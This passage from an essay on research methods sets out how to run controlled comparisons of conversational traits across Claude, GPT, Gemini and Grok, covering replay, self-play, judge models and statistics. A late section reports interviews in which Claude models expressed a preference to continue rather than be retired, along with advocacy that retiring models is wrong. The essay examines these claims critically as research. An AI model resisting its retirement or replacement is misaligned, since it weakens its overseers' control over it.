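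Explorers who kept no such record could make predictions about new conversations. Before each of 20 fresh chats between two models, an explorer could write down which one will comment on the conversation first, and somebody else could check the answer. If the two models were equally likely to go first, someone guessing would be right 15 times or more only about 2% of the time. This test can detect what explorers have learned even if they can't put it into words. It works only with models that are still running, so the old logs are the best evidence left for the Claude models of Act I.

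## What a controlled comparison would require

Explorers who correctly predict what happens in fresh chats have learned something about the models, though they may not be able to say what. To find out whether models differ in a particular trait, researchers have to set up the conversations themselves. Suppose they want to know whether Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok differ in how often they comment on the conversation itself, the habit that leads observers to call a model reflective. Their study could have three arms. In the replay arm, each model writes the next message of the same frozen transcripts. In the self-play arm, copies of one model talk to one another. In the mixed arm, all four models share a chat, and the researchers vary the speaking order and the names.

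### Decisions to make before the first run

The researchers first define the trait precisely enough that two strangers would apply the definition the same way. A message might count if it describes or judges the exchange, such as how the participants are talking or where the discussion is heading. By that definition, "We keep agreeing with each other" would count, but "I agree" would not, because it only answers a point. The researchers have to decide in advance whether to count borderline cases, such as the summary "So far we have three options." El Kandoussi worked out his definitions on about 35 pilot runs, then froze them and left the pilot runs out of his results.

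They also have to choose the unit of analysis, or what counts as one observation. Messages from the same chat resemble one another, so the unit should be the conversation. The choice can change a result. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) tested four models in simulations that each put ten agents through the same script of mounting social pressure. One question was whether agents that echoed more of their ethical instructions also reasoned more deeply, judged more consistently and paid more attention to one another. All three correlations were small but statistically significant across 413 runs, but none was significant across the 24 combinations of model, instruction and language that the runs came from. Fukui relied on the 24 combinations because runs from the same combination aren't independent. But one of the correlations was larger across the combinations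 than across the runs (0.26 against 0.19), so the lack of significance partly reflects the small number of observations.

Ko and Geiping's judge model classed 33% of Claude Haiku's moves in self-play as comments on the conversation, against 12% for the next-highest model. Based on that result, a prediction for this study could be that Claude will comment on the conversation in a larger share of its replay messages than each of the other three models, by at least 15 percentage points.

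Predictions need to be tested on new data. Fukui publicly registered three predictions and reported that runs of Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese confirmed all of them, but those runs came from the earlier study that had suggested the predictions. Fukui ran new simulations only for the other three models, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In those simulations, one of 18 tests supported a prediction, and that result was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

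Finally, the researchers record the exact version of each model and the date of every run, and they shuffle the order of the runs. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, gave every model its six test pitches in the same order, so nobody could separate the effect of a pitch from a change in the model during testing. Outsiders can't see such changes, because the provider controls the model and the information about it. If all of Claude's replies came on a Monday and all of Grok's on a Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like a difference in character.

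### Replay

For the replay arm, the researchers collect 40 transcripts, each from a different conversation, and cut each one off partway through. Each of the four models receives the same text and writes the next message five times per transcript, for a total of 800 replies. Each model joins as a participant who has not yet spoken, under a neutral name. If it took over from an earlier speaker, one model might be continuing its own words while the other three continued somebody else's.

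In the replay arm, the four models have the same chat partners, instructions and place in the order, and they receive the same attention from people. Any difference between their replies must therefore come from the models or chance. But replay produces only one message from each model, so it can't show whether Claude would have steered the conversation to that point, or what the others would have done after reading its reply.

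Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, used a simple form of replay. They had watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT in 60 sessions. They then gave the opening prompt of each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same three people coded the replies. ChatGPT had suggested next steps in 53 of its 60 opening replies, while Gemini and Claude did so in none. Claude described the basic elements of its charts, such as the variables they plotted, in two replies, compared with 41 for ChatGPT and 36 for Gemini. It usually began with the patterns in the data. ChatGPT's charts averaged 2.47 design flaws, compared with 1.05 for Claude's and 0.72 for Gemini's.

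Lee and colleagues state that this comparison covers only replies to opening prompts. This limit matters particularly for suggestions, because 12 of the 20 participants copied one of ChatGPT's suggestions into a later prompt. Suggestions therefore shape the rest of a session, and a replay that stops after one reply can't show how sessions with Claude or Gemini would have gone without them.

There are other reasons to be careful with these results. Each system answered each prompt once, and all 60 prompts came from just six tasks. The coders had built their list of faults from ChatGPT's sessions, so they may have been better at spotting its typical faults than those of the other systems. Claude's interactive dashboards would have made it easy to recognise. Lee and colleagues used each company's app with its default settings, so they compared products rather than models alone.

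AI companies also use replay. One of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, lists a test for destructive behaviour based on resampling Claude Code transcripts.

The 800 replies can't detect small differences. Suppose the models comment on the conversation in about 20% of their replies, and the true gap between two models varies from transcript to transcript with a standard deviation of 20 points. With N transcripts and K replies from each model to each transcript, the variance of the error in the average gap is about

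(0.04 + 0.32/K) / N

Here 0.04 is the square of 20%, and 0.32 is the variance that chance adds when each of the two models writes one reply.

| Transcripts | Replies per model to each | Total replies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 160 | 9.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 800 | 5.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 800 | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 20 | 3,200 | 3.7 points |
| 160 | 5 | 3,200 | 2.5 points |

As with forks, adding new transcripts helps more than collecting extra replies to the same ones. Repeated replies are still useful because they show how much a model varies at a single point in a conversation, and because good transcripts take work to collect.

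With a typical error of 5.1 points, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. If the true gap between two models is 15 points, the study will find a gap clearly above zero about 84% of the time, compared with only about half the time if the true gap is 10 points. This is why the prediction specifies 15 points. Detecting smaller gaps reliably would require more transcripts.

### Self-play and mixed groups

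In the self-play arm, four copies of one model talk for five rounds, or 20 messages. With 4 models, 10 topics and 3 runs of each combination, there are 120 chats. This arm shows how a model behaves when no other model influences it, including habits that build up slowly. Fish told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that copies of Claude drifted into spiritual talk even when their conversations began as adversarial. Replaying a single message would probably miss a drift like that.

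Self-play exaggerates differences in any trait that a model encourages in its partners, and it doesn't explain what causes them. In his conversation with Fish, Bowman described the differences between Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus as "so far from being controlled experiments" that they reveal little about where the behaviour comes from. Likewise, all three arms can show that two models differ, but finding out which part of the training caused the difference would require varying the training.

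The mixed arm is the closest to an ordinary shared chat. All four models talk for five rounds in one of four balanced speaking orders, under either neutral or real names. The topics are the same as in self-play, and any human messages come from a fixed script. Running each combination of 4 orders, 2 naming schemes and 10 topics 3 times gives 240 chats. The researchers can average over order and names, or measure how much each affects the results.

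In the mixed arm, each model always has the same three partners. Claude talks with GPT, Gemini and Grok but never with another Claude, and GPT never talks with another GPT. The mixed chats alone therefore can't separate a model's own conduct from its influence on the others, but combining them with self-play can. Let S be the gap between two models' own conduct, averaged over partners, and P the gap between their influence on others. If each speaker responds to the average influence of its three partners, then

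self-play gap = S + P

mixed-group gap = S − P/3

Solving for the two unknowns gives

S = (self-play gap + 3 × mixed-group gap) / 4

P = 3 × (self-play gap − mixed-group gap) / 4

Suppose Claude comments on the conversation 26 points more often than GPT in self-play, but only 10 points more often in the mixed groups. Then S = (26 + 30)/4 = 14 and P = 3 × 16/4 = 12. An observer who saw only the shared chat would estimate the difference as 10 points instead of 14.

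Replay gives a separate estimate of S, because every model in it responds to the same partners. If replay also shows a gap of about 14 points, the researchers can be more confident in the calculation. A very different result would suggest that the models don't respond to their partners' average influence, perhaps because one insistent speaker affects them more than the others do, or that they behave differently when they have just joined.

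### What it would cost

The three arms produce 800 + 2,400 + 4,800 = 8,000 messages. Each speaker rereads the whole chat before its turn, so if each message is 250 tokens long, a 20-message chat involves reading about 50,000 tokens and writing 5,000. The 360 chats then involve reading 18 million tokens and writing 1.8 million. If each replay transcript is 5,000 tokens long, the 800 replies add 4 million tokens read and 0.2 million written.

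Providers' prices differ and change often, so these figures assume $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The messages cost about $160. If each model also writes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before every message, that adds $200. Two judge models, each reading 2,000 tokens and writing 100 for every message, add another $200, for a total of about $560.

El Kandoussi's spending suggests this is the right order of magnitude. For 13,786 messages, he spent about $100 on running his models and $200 on judging, but he used cheaper, open-weight models. The human check may be the most expensive part. If two people each score 400 messages at a minute per message, they need more than 13 hours in total.

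### Scoring the messages

Whoever scores the messages should not know which model wrote them. The software replaces names with neutral labels, hides phrases such as "as Claude, I", removes bold type and emojis, and shuffles the messages. Each judge model sees one message and the five before it, because it needs that context to recognise a comment on the conversation. Style may still give a model away, so after scoring each message the judge also guesses which model wrote it. If it guesses right far more than a quarter of the time, the researchers can check whether its scores depend on its guesses.

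One judge model isn't enough, because judges can disagree sharply about the same replies. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a tool for measuring traits such as politeness and verbosity. In an analysis added in a later revision, they gave ten models the same 500 prompts and compared each reply with one from GPT-4o. For each of 40 traits, a judge model chose the reply that showed more of the trait, or said that the trait didn't apply. They combined the choices into a score that runs from −1 to 1:

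strength = relevance × (2 × agreement − 1)

Relevance is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked one reply over the other, and agreement is the share of those picks that went to the tested model. Suppose a judge finds politeness relevant in 60% of comparisons and picks the tested model in 75% of those. Agreement of 75% becomes 0.5 on a scale where 50% is 0 and 100% is 1, so the strength is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

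Findeis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Claude Haiku 4.5 judge all the replies. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (+0.47), while the Claude judge rated it less polite (−0.22). For casual language, GPT-5.1 scored 0.03 with the Gemini judge and 0.63 with the Claude judge. The judges agreed much more closely about visible features. Both gave all three Gemini models between 0.65 and 0.71 for using bold and italic type.

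On average, judges' favouritism towards their own families explains little of this. When Claude replaced Gemini as the judge, the Gemini models scored 0.025 lower relative to the GPT models, and the Claude models scored 0.016 higher. On single traits, however, the typical shift was 0.11 for the Gemini models and 0.07 for the Claude models, and the largest was 0.54. Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether a judge favours its own family or understands a trait differently. They recommend confirming any difference on a single trait with a second judge from another family. The order of the ten models on a trait was fairly stable, with a median correlation of 0.83 between the judges.

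In one chart, they also replaced the trait "casual language" with one the judges agreed on more, and explained why. That is reasonable for an illustration, but in a study of character, dropping a trait because the judges disagree would make the remaining measurements look more reliable than they are.

For a comparison of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the two judges could come from developers whose models aren't taking part, such as Alibaba and Mistral. The researchers would publish each judge's results separately, and the prediction would have to hold for both judges.

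Two judges can agree and still make the same mistakes. When El Kandoussi's judges looked for comments on the conversation, their agreement with each other was 0.77, but Gemini's agreement with the human checker was only 0.56. The checker also found that messages to the whole group had been counted as reactions to the model that kept failing, because they included its name. El Kandoussi wrote a rule to remove these cases.

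People don't always agree with one another either. The agreement score, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two scorers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two of the researchers behind *Feedback Forensics* scored 101 pairs of replies by hand. They agreed 78% of the time on whether politeness was relevant, but κ was only 0.09, because they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. The same problem affects any rare trait. If two people each find a comment on the conversation in 10% of messages and agree on 90% of messages, κ is 0.44. The researchers should therefore have two people score a sample of pilot messages, and rewrite the definition if κ is low. For the main study, the same two people could score 100 random messages from each model.

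Long messages give a model more room to comment on the conversation, so the researchers must also decide how to adjust for length. In Fukui's Japanese simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to other agents more than five times as often as GPT-4o mini per run (286 references against 54), but less than twice as often per 1,000 characters (6.10 against 3.25). In English, Sonnet made more than twice as many references as Qwen3-Next in total but slightly fewer per 1,000 characters, so either model could be reported as more attentive to others, depending on the measure. In a shared chat, where people read whole messages, the share of messages that comment on the conversation is probably the better main measure, with the rate per 1,000 words as a check.

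### The statistical model

To analyse the replay arm, the researchers estimate how likely each model is to comment on the conversation, while allowing some transcripts to invite more comments than others. If p is the probability that a reply from model m to transcript k contains a comment, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + a_m + t_k + g_mk

The left side is the log-odds, which can be any number, so the terms on the right can be added without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. The baseline is μ, and the effect of the model, a_m, is what the study is about. The term t_k is how much the transcript raises or lowers the log-odds of a comment for every model, and g_mk is the additional effect specific to this model and transcript. If one model has a probability of 20% and another's effect is 0.9 higher, with the other terms equal, the second model's probability is about 38%.

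Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. The four values of a_m are fixed effects, which the researchers want to know individually. The values of t_k and g_mk are random effects, which the researchers treat as a sample from all the transcripts they might have used. They need to know how much transcripts vary, but not that transcript 17 in particular invites many comments. If they left out g_mk, they would treat replies to the same transcript as independent. With 20 replies per transcript, this would make the typical error look like 2 points when it is 3.7.

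Self-play and the mixed groups need more terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + a_m + o_r + n_s + t_k + g_mk + c_j + h_mj

Here o_r is the effect of speaking in position r, n_s is the effect of neutral or real names, and t_k now stands for the topic. The term c_j allows chat j to have more comments than usual, and h_mj allows model m to behave unusually in that chat. The researchers fit this equation to the two arms separately, leaving out n_s in self-play, because pooling the arms would obscure the difference between S and P. They can also let the effect of names differ between models.

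Having only ten topics limits how precisely these arms can estimate the gap between two models in other conversations. If that gap varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over ten topics has a typical error of 10/√10 = 3.2 points, however many times the researchers run each chat.

The study has to be able to refute the predicted difference. If the predicted gap between Claude and GPT in replay is 15 points, a 95% interval from −8 to 12 would refute the prediction because it excludes 15. An interval from −2 to 18 would be inconclusive because it includes both 0 and 15. People often report the second result as "no difference", which the data would not support.

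Differences that appear in only part of the study would narrow or undermine the claim:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude leads in self-play but not in replay | The copies encourage one another, or the habit needs time to build up |
| Claude leads in replay but not in the mixed groups | The other models pick up the habit from Claude |
| Claude leads only when the chat uses real names | The models are responding to the names |
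| Claude leads under only one judge | The judges understand the trait differently |
| Copies of one model differ as much as different models do | Chance or position is enough to explain the differences |

The prediction requires Claude to lead all three other models, so a lucky result against one of them can't confirm it. Comparing all six pairs of models afterwards would instead produce at least one "significant" difference in about a fifth of studies, even if the four models were identical.

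### Still Alive

*Still Alive*, Anima Labs' archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement, already goes some way towards this kind of control. Anima Labs used very different interviewers, which varied what the social relations model calls the partner, and reports that the models' preference for continuing held up. It also analysed the wording of the interviews and the models' internal activity, and published the transcripts so that others can rescore them.

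These interviews are much better evidence than a collection of screenshots, but they can't show that the preference is particular to Claude. Anima Labs interviewed no models from other developers, and GPT or Gemini might answer the same way. The topic also encourages a certain kind of answer, since almost any character in a story would rather go on living. As a control, interviewers could ask the same models about an ending that doesn't affect them, such as a library closing, to see whether they argue against endings in general.

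The people who ran the project also had a stake in the outcome. Tessera and Janus, who both founded Anima Labs, argue in *On Deprecations* (2025) that retiring language models is wrong and that companies should avoid it. Their view is a good reason for somebody else to score the transcripts without knowing which model or interviewer produced them. It doesn't make the result false, and they may have come to it partly because of the models' answers.

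Anthropic, which has an interest in being able to retire models, got a different answer from a pilot interview. It reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6, a revised version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was generally neutral about its own retirement. The two results may not conflict, because the models, questions and interviewers all differed, and Anthropic's pilot was small.

Replaying the interviews could narrow down why the two projects' results differ. Researchers could take interviews from both projects, cut them off just before the main question and have the same models continue both sets. If the models were neutral after Anthropic's questions and distressed after Anima Labs' questions, the way of asking would explain much of the difference. Anima Labs says that Arc, its platform for group chats between models, keeps retired models accessible and lets conversations branch. If the older Claude models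 are among them, Arc may already have much of what a replay needs.

### Whether control destroys what it studies

Many explorers would object that a study like this removes what makes the models interesting. In its guide to evaluating models' welfare, Anima Labs warns that reducing a rich understanding to a list of metrics "can actively misinform", because nobody can predict which aspect of a model's behaviour will be most informative. Its general principles include protecting "fragile signals" and observing before optimising. On this view, 20 messages between agents called Agent-A and Agent-B, on a topic neither chose, would reveal very little about either model's character.

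Some evidence supports the objection. Gemma's frustration appeared only after several rejections, and El Kandoussi's models became nearly indistinguishable without two lines about being in a group. A study with too little context can therefore miss a real difference. The question about comments on the conversation is also narrow. Two models might comment equally often, one always kindly and the other always sarcastically, and the three arms would show no difference.

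But frozen transcripts can come from the open chats themselves. If an explorer thinks Claude becomes unusually thoughtful after two hours of conversation in a Discord channel, the researchers can give all four models that conversation, including its jokes, quarrels and history, as their starting point. Replay leaves out only what happened after the point where the transcript was cut.

The explorers could also help choose the 40 transcripts. Half could come from a fixed rule, such as cutting a random conversation at a random message. For the other half, explorers who know each model well could nominate five conversations in which they think that model's character shows most clearly. Each model needs the same number of nominations, because conversations that suit Claude would otherwise dominate. If the explorers are right that character needs the right setting, the models should differ more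 in the nominated transcripts than in the random ones. With 20 transcripts in each half, the study would reliably detect this only if the gap between two models were almost 30 points wider in the nominated half.

If a model shows a trait only with one person, after months of shared history, a replay can't fully test whether the trait belongs to the model. The other models would receive the text up to the cut, but the person developed their habits of replying with the original one. The trait may still be real, but it would be a pair effect, and a stranger would have little reason to expect it from the model.
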